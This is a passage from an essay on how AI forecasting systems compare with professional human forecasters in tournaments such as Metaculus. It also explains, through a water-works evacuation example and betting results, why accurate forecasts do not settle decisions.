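The best evidence against the argument comes from tournaments in which AI models and people forecast real events. Neither can know the outcomes in advance, and the questions aren't limited to moments that later became famous. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that the systems could overtake them by mid-2027.

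The gap was closing faster than that. Ten professionals and a team of the leading AI systems both forecast 99 of the questions in a tournament that ran from January to April. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and compared their accuracy. A negative score means the AI team did worse.

| Tournament | AI team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
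| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The professionals did better on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but when the AI team did better, it often won by a wider margin. The difference between the teams was no longer statistically significant, though this does not prove they were equally good. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a regularly updated set of questions. By September, an AI system had won a separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, and others had come second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that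 tournament results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. A year earlier, the forecaster thought the best models couldn't compete, but now considers them close to human performance.

The models should not be doing this well if training on retrospective text left them unable to judge unfinished events. Their developers have probably not replaced the histories and memoirs in the pretraining data with duty logs, so the models' success is a serious objection to the claim that later training and better tools can't make up for any gaps the text leaves.

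Part of the correction may be a simple instruction. In the standard prompt for its own AI systems, Metaculus asks for the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly. The reminder is useful for a model trained on too much writing about disasters, although Metaculus doesn't report how much it improves the forecasts. The systems also receive summaries of current news, and the most successful ones combine several models or use paywalled data.

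Companies also practise on old questions, giving their systems snapshots of past data and comparing different instructions. Remembering the outcomes can inflate a system's results on these questions, but not its score in a live tournament.

### Why a good forecaster may still decide badly

A question in a forecasting tournament has a deadline and exact rules for settling it, and someone has already decided that it is worth asking. In an emergency, people also have to work out what to ask, and a forecast alone doesn't determine what they should do.

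Suppose the duty engineer at the water works asks a forecaster how likely it is that people on Mill Lane will be hurt tonight. The chance of a real leak is 20%, everyone left behind in a leak would be hurt, and the forecaster expects the engineer to evacuate in 95% of real leaks. The correct forecast is then

P(injuries) = 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

If the engineer takes the low figure as a reason not to evacuate, the chance becomes

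P(injuries | do(no evacuation)) = 20%

The forecast was accurate, but it was based on the assumption that she would act. She needed a forecast for each choice open to her. Many of the questions in the Middle East study had the same limitation. A president who has a good estimate of whether Washington will strike Iran still doesn't know from it whether striking is wise.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does, than at ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. For example, it may predict more injuries if officials order an evacuation, because the circumstances that lead them to order one may themselves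 make injuries more likely.

To decide when to wait, a system also has to estimate how much the next report could change its forecast and how much harm the delay could do. Suppose two alarms each have a 20% chance of being real. For the first, a technician will be at the door in two minutes, and the report will move the probability to about 90% or 2%. For the second, no further information is coming. Waiting may be sensible for the first alarm but pointless for the second. Tournament scores don't directly measure how well a system makes these estimates, and they don't show whether it would ask the technician for a report.

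According to Telling the Future, an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. That speed is a large advantage in a tournament, but half an hour would have been too long for the engineer, who had only twelve minutes to choose between two sensors.

Betting on forecasts comes closer to making decisions, because a trader has to choose when to act and how much to risk. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its system disagreed with the market. One of the developers behind a rival system, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Stories like the second one are famous partly because they are exceptional, and traders who lose their stake get less attention. Unlike the engineer, who has to give the fire service an answer about Mill Lane, a trader can also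 ignore any question that looks too uncertain.
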